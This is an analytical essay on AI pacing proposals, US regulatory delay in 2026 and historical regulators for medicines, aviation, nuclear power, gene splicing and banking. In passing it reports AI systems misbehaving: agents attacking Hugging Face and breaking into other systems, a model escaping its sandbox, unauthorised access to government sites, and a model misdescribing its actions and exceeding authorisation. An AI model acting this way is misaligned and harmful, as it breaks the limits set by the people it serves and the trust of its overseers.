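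The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to use it, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Signatures later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan. The statement is good evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence that competitive pressure leaves them no choice, because "our rivals would overtake us" is also a convenient belief for a company. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented when signing that he would like developers to start designing the tools for pacing AI voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

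OpenAI was in a particularly awkward position in early September. It reported that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day of work its human researchers did. Yet its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then do the same.

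In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the OpenAI agents' unprompted attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023, he had seen little sense in calls for a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

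Amodei's only unconditional commitment was to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require agreement among developers in democratic countries, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle, because it is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Worldwide limits would also require agreement with authoritarian governments, and China promptly said it had no plans to slow down.

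The other company heads promised less:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea of a slower pace the next day. He expected it to have a cost but thought it would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also matched the promise on evaluators.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, but that parts of the plan needed more thought.
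- Elon Musk supported the proposal. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, mentions no specific commitment from him or Hassabis.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators, but he also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI".

### What they have done since

The promised evaluators have arrived, but OpenAI gave them much narrower access than Altman had suggested. The companies have also slowed down a little on their own, which neither company would do in the simple version of the game.

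OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety at the same time. It paused again in September, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. On September 28 it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

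Competition continued when OpenAI postponed a model release. Anthropic released a new mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. Anthropic had presumably planned that release earlier, and Sonnet is not its most capable line, but it gave customers an alternative to waiting for OpenAI. A few days before, both companies had launched new models on the same day, with price cuts of up to half. By late November OpenAI had a more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a still stronger model that it had not released.

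Developers have been slower to agree on joint limits. Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every developer to agree. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (2026), Pachocki proposed on November 22 that developers set shared thresholds and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

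On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

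Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a rule for the whole industry, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait about a fifth as long on its own as it would if every company had to wait. This is roughly how a company in the prisoner's dilemma would behave if it had some worries about its own safety and did not trust its rivals to wait.

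Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safeguards improve. They also complained that OpenAI had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed the same standards, and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). The first complaint is almost exactly the verification problem in the game. As for the second, only OpenAI knows how large the disadvantage was, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

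### Publicity or good business?

Some critics think these calls mainly serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that in September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. An agreement to slow down could keep today's leaders in front and save them a lot of money on training. OpenAI also had a practical reason to like the idea. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that when Altman discussed a joint pause with employees in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Other sceptics doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics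 aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

There is some evidence for these critics' view. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay, so caution was not bad publicity. Both companies kept releasing models and cutting prices after their leaders had asked for a slower pace. But shelving a finished model is an expensive way to get attention. Amodei has also argued that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Someone who wanted only light regulation would probably not ask for either, although large companies can usually afford to comply with strict rules more easily than small ones can.

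Amodei (2026) gives a more hopeful account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describing a "race to the top" in which competition rewards responsible companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the game, a good reputation would have to be worth more than 2 to make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account well. So does the rise in Anthropic's share price, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. It is too early to tell whether rivals will copy Anthropic's waiting period.

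But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

Competition also rewards some kinds of safety more than others. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its own actions inaccurately and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Customers dislike both faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them before launch. Customers have much less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers, such as better security around an unreleased model they may never use.

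## Why did lawmakers and regulators act so late?

If competition keeps the companies from slowing down on their own, a government could in principle slow them all down together. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later Congress has given nobody the power to hold back a dangerous model. Some of the delay reflects honest uncertainty about the risks. The rest comes from a shortage of experts in government, well-funded opposition, and a legislative process that lets many people stop a bill. This account is mostly about the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and the European Commission already has such powers.

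### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect. This gap creates the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long.

Waiting for more evidence has limited value, because tests of AI are poor at predicting what happens outside the test. In one study, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of more reliable models. And by the time researchers understand one model well, its developer has usually replaced it.

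The developers also hold most of the evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did in internal tests. The cost of developing a model makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year for leading models since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it can hide facts that a regulator needs, such as whether a developer filtered material on biological threats out of the training data, which can keep a model from learning about them.

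AI companies control much of the evidence that could justify strict rules on them. They can withhold some of it without being dishonest. For example, Anthropic had a plausible reason for redacting parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research.

The dilemma is a good reason to hesitate before requiring a licence for every new model, but a much weaker reason to hesitate before requiring disclosure, because disclosure produces the missing evidence. In October 2023, US President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The risks had not become smaller or clearer in the meantime, so uncertainty can't fully explain the delay.

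### Too few experts in government

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a leading model costs $300 million to develop, that budget would cover about 3% of the cost.

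The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, officials hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. More recently, according to two former officials, the White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

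Members of Congress know that the budget is too small. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The evidence dilemma therefore affected the budget of the body that was supposed to collect the evidence. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

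Pay is only part of the difficulty. An American civil servant rarely earns much more than $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered their most sought-after researchers many millions. Britain has still managed to recruit good people to its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading developers. That is about as many people as Anthropic alone moved from building models to safety and security work this autumn. But the institute still lacks legal power, although the government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models.

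### Organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI regulation fits this theory fairly well. The benefits of preventing a disaster are spread across everyone, while the costs of regulation fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

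Election spending has been much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that this side of the industry wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic in February.

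The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis of federal records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this for and against a single candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. That is more than twice the federal testing centre's annual budget. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Nobody can tell whether the money decided the result, but other legislators could see that writing an AI law might hurt them in their next election.

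Companies also influence legislation less visibly, by drafting bills. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators had been considering the opposite order, in which the government could block a model it judged unsafe and the company could then challenge the decision in court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The order matters because there is little evidence about a new model, so whoever has to prove their case first will often fail.

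Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Amodei has said publicly that states should remain free to pass stricter ones in most areas. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it. Lawmakers with few experts of their own are more likely to rely on such drafts.

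### Many ways to stop a bill

Madison's design makes it hard for anyone to seize power, but it also makes it hard to create new checks. A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it. If a bill had an independent 80% chance at each of these six steps, it would become law only about 26% of the time. In reality the chances aren't independent, since a very popular bill will probably pass every step, but most AI bills have not been that popular.

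The hardest issue has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order instead. Because an order cannot cancel a state law, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. Six months later, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI.

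The White House also sent Congress a blueprint for a federal law in March 2026, but by August no such framework had left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had offered a compromise draft that would place safety duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an immediate backlash. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The head of another safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption.

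Many Republicans want preemption as part of any federal safety law, and many safety advocates won't accept it without much stronger federal rules, if at all. Each side can block the other's preferred law, so lawmakers who want no federal rules can get that result without arguing for it.

Even bills with broad support have stalled. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor by September 17. One would require developers to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, had signalled that it would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

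Senate action depended heavily on Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By late September his talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated by that", according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

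On September 29, the day Trump signed the accord with AI companies, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI bill, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily".

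Cruz's objection was fairly ordinary. The bill was so new that it had no number, and senators often request unanimous consent for major bills knowing that someone will refuse. His worry about haste was fair, but the slower route ran through his own committee, so he stood in the way of both routes. The next day he blocked a fellow Republican's bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

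### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and shared it only with selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About eight weeks later, Trump signed the June order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. The reviews concentrate on cybersecurity, which was also the reason for the alarm about Mythos. Mythos may therefore have prompted the order, though the timing doesn't prove it.

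Then, over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which gave lawmakers something more concrete than a forecast. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc that agents could cause, and demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several other bipartisan efforts began or resumed that month, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks. One was a bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate.

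Trump also acted, though erratically. On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and fifteen days later he signed a safety accord with the people who had warned about it.

Public opinion probably mattered less than the incidents, at least at first. In 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% a year earlier, but Congress passed no AI safety law in response. By October 2026, most adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll. A majority can hold an opinion for years without voting on it, and politicians usually notice when people start to.

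Only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) connects this change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had a stake in saying so. Democrats did well in the midterms generally, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and the result has not yet changed any law.

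### Fast action without binding law

These events show that a government can respond to AI within weeks. The September accord came only 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. But the accord and the June order are both voluntary, which is partly why they were quick. A president can ask companies for something without anyone's permission, but he usually needs a law from Congress to compel them. He or his successor can also reverse the policy later. Biden's reporting rule did bind developers and arrived only eleven months after ChatGPT, but it lasted less than 15 months.

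California is a partial exception. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the milder SB 53, which took effect about three months later. So a legislature can pass binding laws fairly quickly, at least when one party controls the state and the law requires little beyond what the leading companies already do.

Congress can also pass strong laws quickly after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Solender observes that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, and points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, thought the Senate should return before the election if AI caused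 a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take the matter up afterwards. Judging by 2026, a few alarming break-ins are enough to bring about an accord, but not a law.

### Was the delay prudent?

Lawmakers were arguably right to wait. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by how people used it and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the next year, and negotiators had to add such rules. If the EU had passed the original draft quickly, it would have had a detailed law that largely missed the systems now causing the most concern.

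Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure. The Californian and European laws set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

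But SB 1047 addressed the right risks. It listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the harms developers would have had to guard against, two years before AI agents began breaking into other people's systems. It would also have required independent audits from 2026, and no American state will now require them before 2028. Its weakness was how it chose which models to cover. The legislature could have corrected that later, though possibly not before it had burdened some harmless developers.

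A government that prudently delays regulation for lack of evidence should also gather evidence by paying for good testers, collecting information from developers and publishing what it finds. Britain has done much of this, while the United States repealed its reporting rule and underfunded its testing centre.

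## How long did earlier technologies wait for a national regulator?

Americans waited about 60 years for an agency that could keep an unsafe medicine off the market, but only about one year for one that could forbid a nuclear reactor. For five American cases, the table gives the year the danger became widely known, the year of the first general national law, and the year a public body could first stop an unsafe product or activity. It also lists a later step, because the first body was often weak or had a stake in the industry.

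| Case | Danger known | First law | First body able to stop it | Wait for the law | Wait for the body | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1879 | 1906 | 1938 | 27 years | 59 years | 1962: no sale without approval |
| Aviation | 1908 | 1926 | 1926 | 18 years | 18 years | 1958: a single independent safety agency |
| Nuclear power | 1945 | 1946 | 1946 | 1 year | 1 year | 1975: a regulator that does not promote the industry |
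| Gene splicing | 1973 | None | 1976, for funded research | None passed | 3 years | None |
| Banking after 2008 | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 years | 3 years | 2015: about a third of the required rules still unfinished |

These waits are longer than the time it takes to build a check, because they include the years before anyone seriously tried to create one. Several of the starting dates are debatable.

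### Medicines

Congress considered nearly 100 bills on food and drugs between 1879 and 1906, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. The historian James Harvey Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* explains why they kept failing. Most covered food, drink and drugs together, so every congressional district had businesses that would have to comply. Those businesses also disagreed with one another. Makers of straight whiskey wanted different rules from makers of blended whiskey, and dairy farmers opposed margarine. Some Southern conservatives thought federal regulation of food and drugs was unconstitutional.

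President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a food law in December 1905. The Senate responded, but House leaders ignored the bill before them. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped end the stalemate in 1906. Its few pages on filthy meatpacking plants cut meat sales in half, and the scandal helped Roosevelt force the bill through the House.

The resulting law was weak. It mainly regulated labels, and a company could sell a new drug without telling the government. Officials could seize a product afterwards if they proved in court that it broke the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress amended the law to cover those claims, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people, which was very hard. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the trial of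 a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government produced death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the salesman.

Officials began drafting a replacement in 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers calculates that five years and one day passed between the bill's introduction and the final vote in Congress. Cavers, who helped write the bill and admits that he is biased, describes the opposition in detail. One drug trade association had 40,000 members, about 37,000 of them retail druggists. Apple growers feared strict limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Magazines worried about losing advertising. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied hard to keep control of drug advertisements. Cavers thought that the opponents expected some law to pass eventually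 and that they concentrated on making it harmless to themselves.

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a good drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the law did not require a toxicity test. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Other counts range from 73 to 107.

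The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act. It sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search sales slips and question salesmen and patients' families. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made, and those six gallons had caused all the deaths.

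President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which earlier versions of the bill had not. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of those versions, though the FDA would have had a better legal basis for seizing the drug afterwards.

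In October 1962, Congress closed two gaps in the 1938 law that thalidomide had exposed, the automatic approval of drugs after 60 days and the loose control of "investigational" drugs. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on high drug prices and misleading advertisements since 1959, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. When thalidomide became front-page news, he added provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously. Companies now needed the agency's explicit approval and had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The agency applied the new standard to older products and found that about a third of the new drugs it had approved since 1938 were ineffective, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

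### Aviation, nuclear power, gene splicing and banking

Aviation had a real regulator from its first national law, passed in 1926. The first aeroplane passenger to die in a crash was flying with Orville Wright in 1908, and fatal accidents were still routine in the 1920s. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, industry leaders urged Congress to act because they thought aviation was too dangerous to reach its commercial potential. The law let the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. In 1931, after a crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, the department grounded planes of the same type.

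By 1956, air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to prevent collisions. On June 30 of that year, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two more collisions, each between a civil and a military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent agency on May 21, the day after the second of these. President Eisenhower signed it three months later, and the agency opened on December 31, only seven months after the bill was introduced but two and a half years after the Grand Canyon crash.

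The United States had a nuclear regulator before it had a nuclear power industry. The atomic bombs of 1945 made the danger obvious, and in 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly, so private companies could not legally build reactors. In 1954 Congress let companies in and told the commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts about the design, and some of the reactor's fuel melted ten years later.

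Critics argued for much of the 1960s that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety rules were too lax. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* recounts that by 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the job of promoting it from the job of regulating it. Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, report that President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and that the new regulator opened 100 days later, on January 19, 1975. It could open that quickly because it inherited the old commission's safety staff and rules. But counting from 1946, it took 29 years to get an independent regulator.

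Scientists themselves raised the alarm about gene splicing, which combines DNA from different species. In 1973 researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and the gene worked. Some colleagues worried that such experiments could produce new germs. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists to stop the riskiest work until they understood it better. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that research could resume under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976.

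The NIH guidelines matched precautions to risk. Ordinary experiments needed only normal laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed none of the bills it considered, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own binding rules in 1977. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money, but it had no such power over private companies. Genentech, the first important one, opened in 1976.

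Unlike the other cases, banking had long-established regulators before its crisis, but there were gaps in what they covered. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the five largest investment banks under a programme the banks could leave at any time. Lehman Brothers, one of the five, collapsed on September 15, 2008. Eleven days later the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

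Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. A year later, a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gained the power to ban abusive loans. The rest took much longer, because the act left regulators to write nearly 400 rules. They finished the Volcker rule, which limits banks' bets with their own money, in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply with most of it. A rule on bankers' bonuses that was due in 2011 was still unfinished in 2024.

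### What made some cases faster?

An existing agency helped in nearly every case where regulation came quickly. The NIH already had grants it could withhold, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started with experienced staff. The FDA could track down the poisonous elixir across 15 states because it already employed inspectors there. Without such an agency, a government still has to hire people and write rules after it passes a law.

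The number of businesses affected also mattered, though less simply. The drug bills of the 1930s threatened small firms all over the country, which Cavers thought made the bills harder to pass than most New Deal laws. Gene splicing in 1974 involved a fairly small group of scientists who mostly depended on one funder. AI has few frontier developers, which should make them easier to supervise but also helps them organise against a law, as Olson's theory predicts. And because they run on private money, no agency can stop them by cancelling a grant.

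Industry support for a regulator also helped. Airlines wanted one because they needed passengers to trust them. Honest food companies supported early food laws because cheap adulterated products were taking their customers. Support was weaker when a law threatened a profitable product. Drug companies, for example, had less to gain from a rule requiring them to prove their medicines worked.

Narrow laws can pass quickly. In late 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them with a diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse. Congress passed a law on vaccines and antitoxins in 1902. From August 1903, producers needed an annual licence, which the government could suspend or revoke, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). A much broader food and drug bill was still stalled then, and other medicines did not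 face a comparable check until 1938. If Congress had waited to cover everything in one law, vaccines might have gone without licensing for another 35 years.

### Do disasters create regulators?

Scholars often say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call this a "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and politicians respond with a law. The five cases only partly fit this narrative. Gene splicing had no disaster, and Congress created the separate nuclear regulator four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

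Disasters can also fail to produce a law. After the elixir deaths, the head of the FDA pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing or blinding people for years, and that others had died of liver damage from cinchophen, a common treatment for rheumatism. Those deaths were spread over time, and Congress had not acted. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls the kind of disaster that does get attention a "focusing event." It is sudden, fairly rare and concentrated in one place or group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The elixir deaths fit this description well. So do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, but they led to voluntary promises and no federal law.

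Even a focusing event may only create an opportunity for change. John Kingdon, another political scientist, interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that a major change becomes likely when all three come together. He called such a moment a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly. People who want a change therefore do best to have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

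Birkland found some support for this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did. He connected the difference to the presence of an organised group of scientists and engineers pressing for better earthquake policy, and the lack of one for hurricanes.

The 1962 drug law fits Kingdon's theory almost perfectly. Its most ambitious requirement was proof that drugs work. That would have done little to keep thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was dangerous but did work as a sedative. The requirement was on the agenda because Kefauver's witnesses had spent years complaining about useless drugs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a similar origin, since Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007, before the worst of the financial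 crisis.

Thalidomide offers a better test of the theory than any single country's history, because it hit several countries at once. Within one country, somebody nearly always has a proposal ready. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, where Kefauver's bill was pending, and Congress acted within a year of the news from Europe. Britain had hundreds of affected births, set up a voluntary system in 1963 and passed its Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany had thousands, but did not pass a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs were safe and effective until 1976. If the size of the disaster decided the speed of the response, West Germany should have acted first and the United States last. The countries differed in many other ways, but this is fairly strong evidence that having a proposal ready speeds the response.

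The 1938 law fits less well. The bill gained its requirement to show safety before sale only after the elixir killed people, so the disaster did shape the law. But it did not end the opposition. The dispute over regulating advertising, one of the main obstacles to the bill, ended only in March 1938, when Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission. In June, apple growers still persuaded the House to let courts suspend the new rules so easily that the agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the old law. House and Senate negotiators weakened that provision at the last moment.

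Laws written after a disaster may also focus too much on preventing a repeat. *New Rules for New Drugs* describes how thalidomide remained a powerful "nightmare case" in drug regulation until the AIDS crisis, when desperate patients demanded faster access to experimental treatments. A regulator with that history can easily worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

### Limits of the comparison

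All five cases eventually produced some kind of check, which makes the record look better than it is. Adding smoking would make it look worse, because the FDA gained power over tobacco only in 2009, 45 years after the US surgeon general warned in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Social media companies still have no dedicated federal regulator more than 20 years after Facebook opened. A fair average would have to include every dangerous technology, and no agreed list exists.

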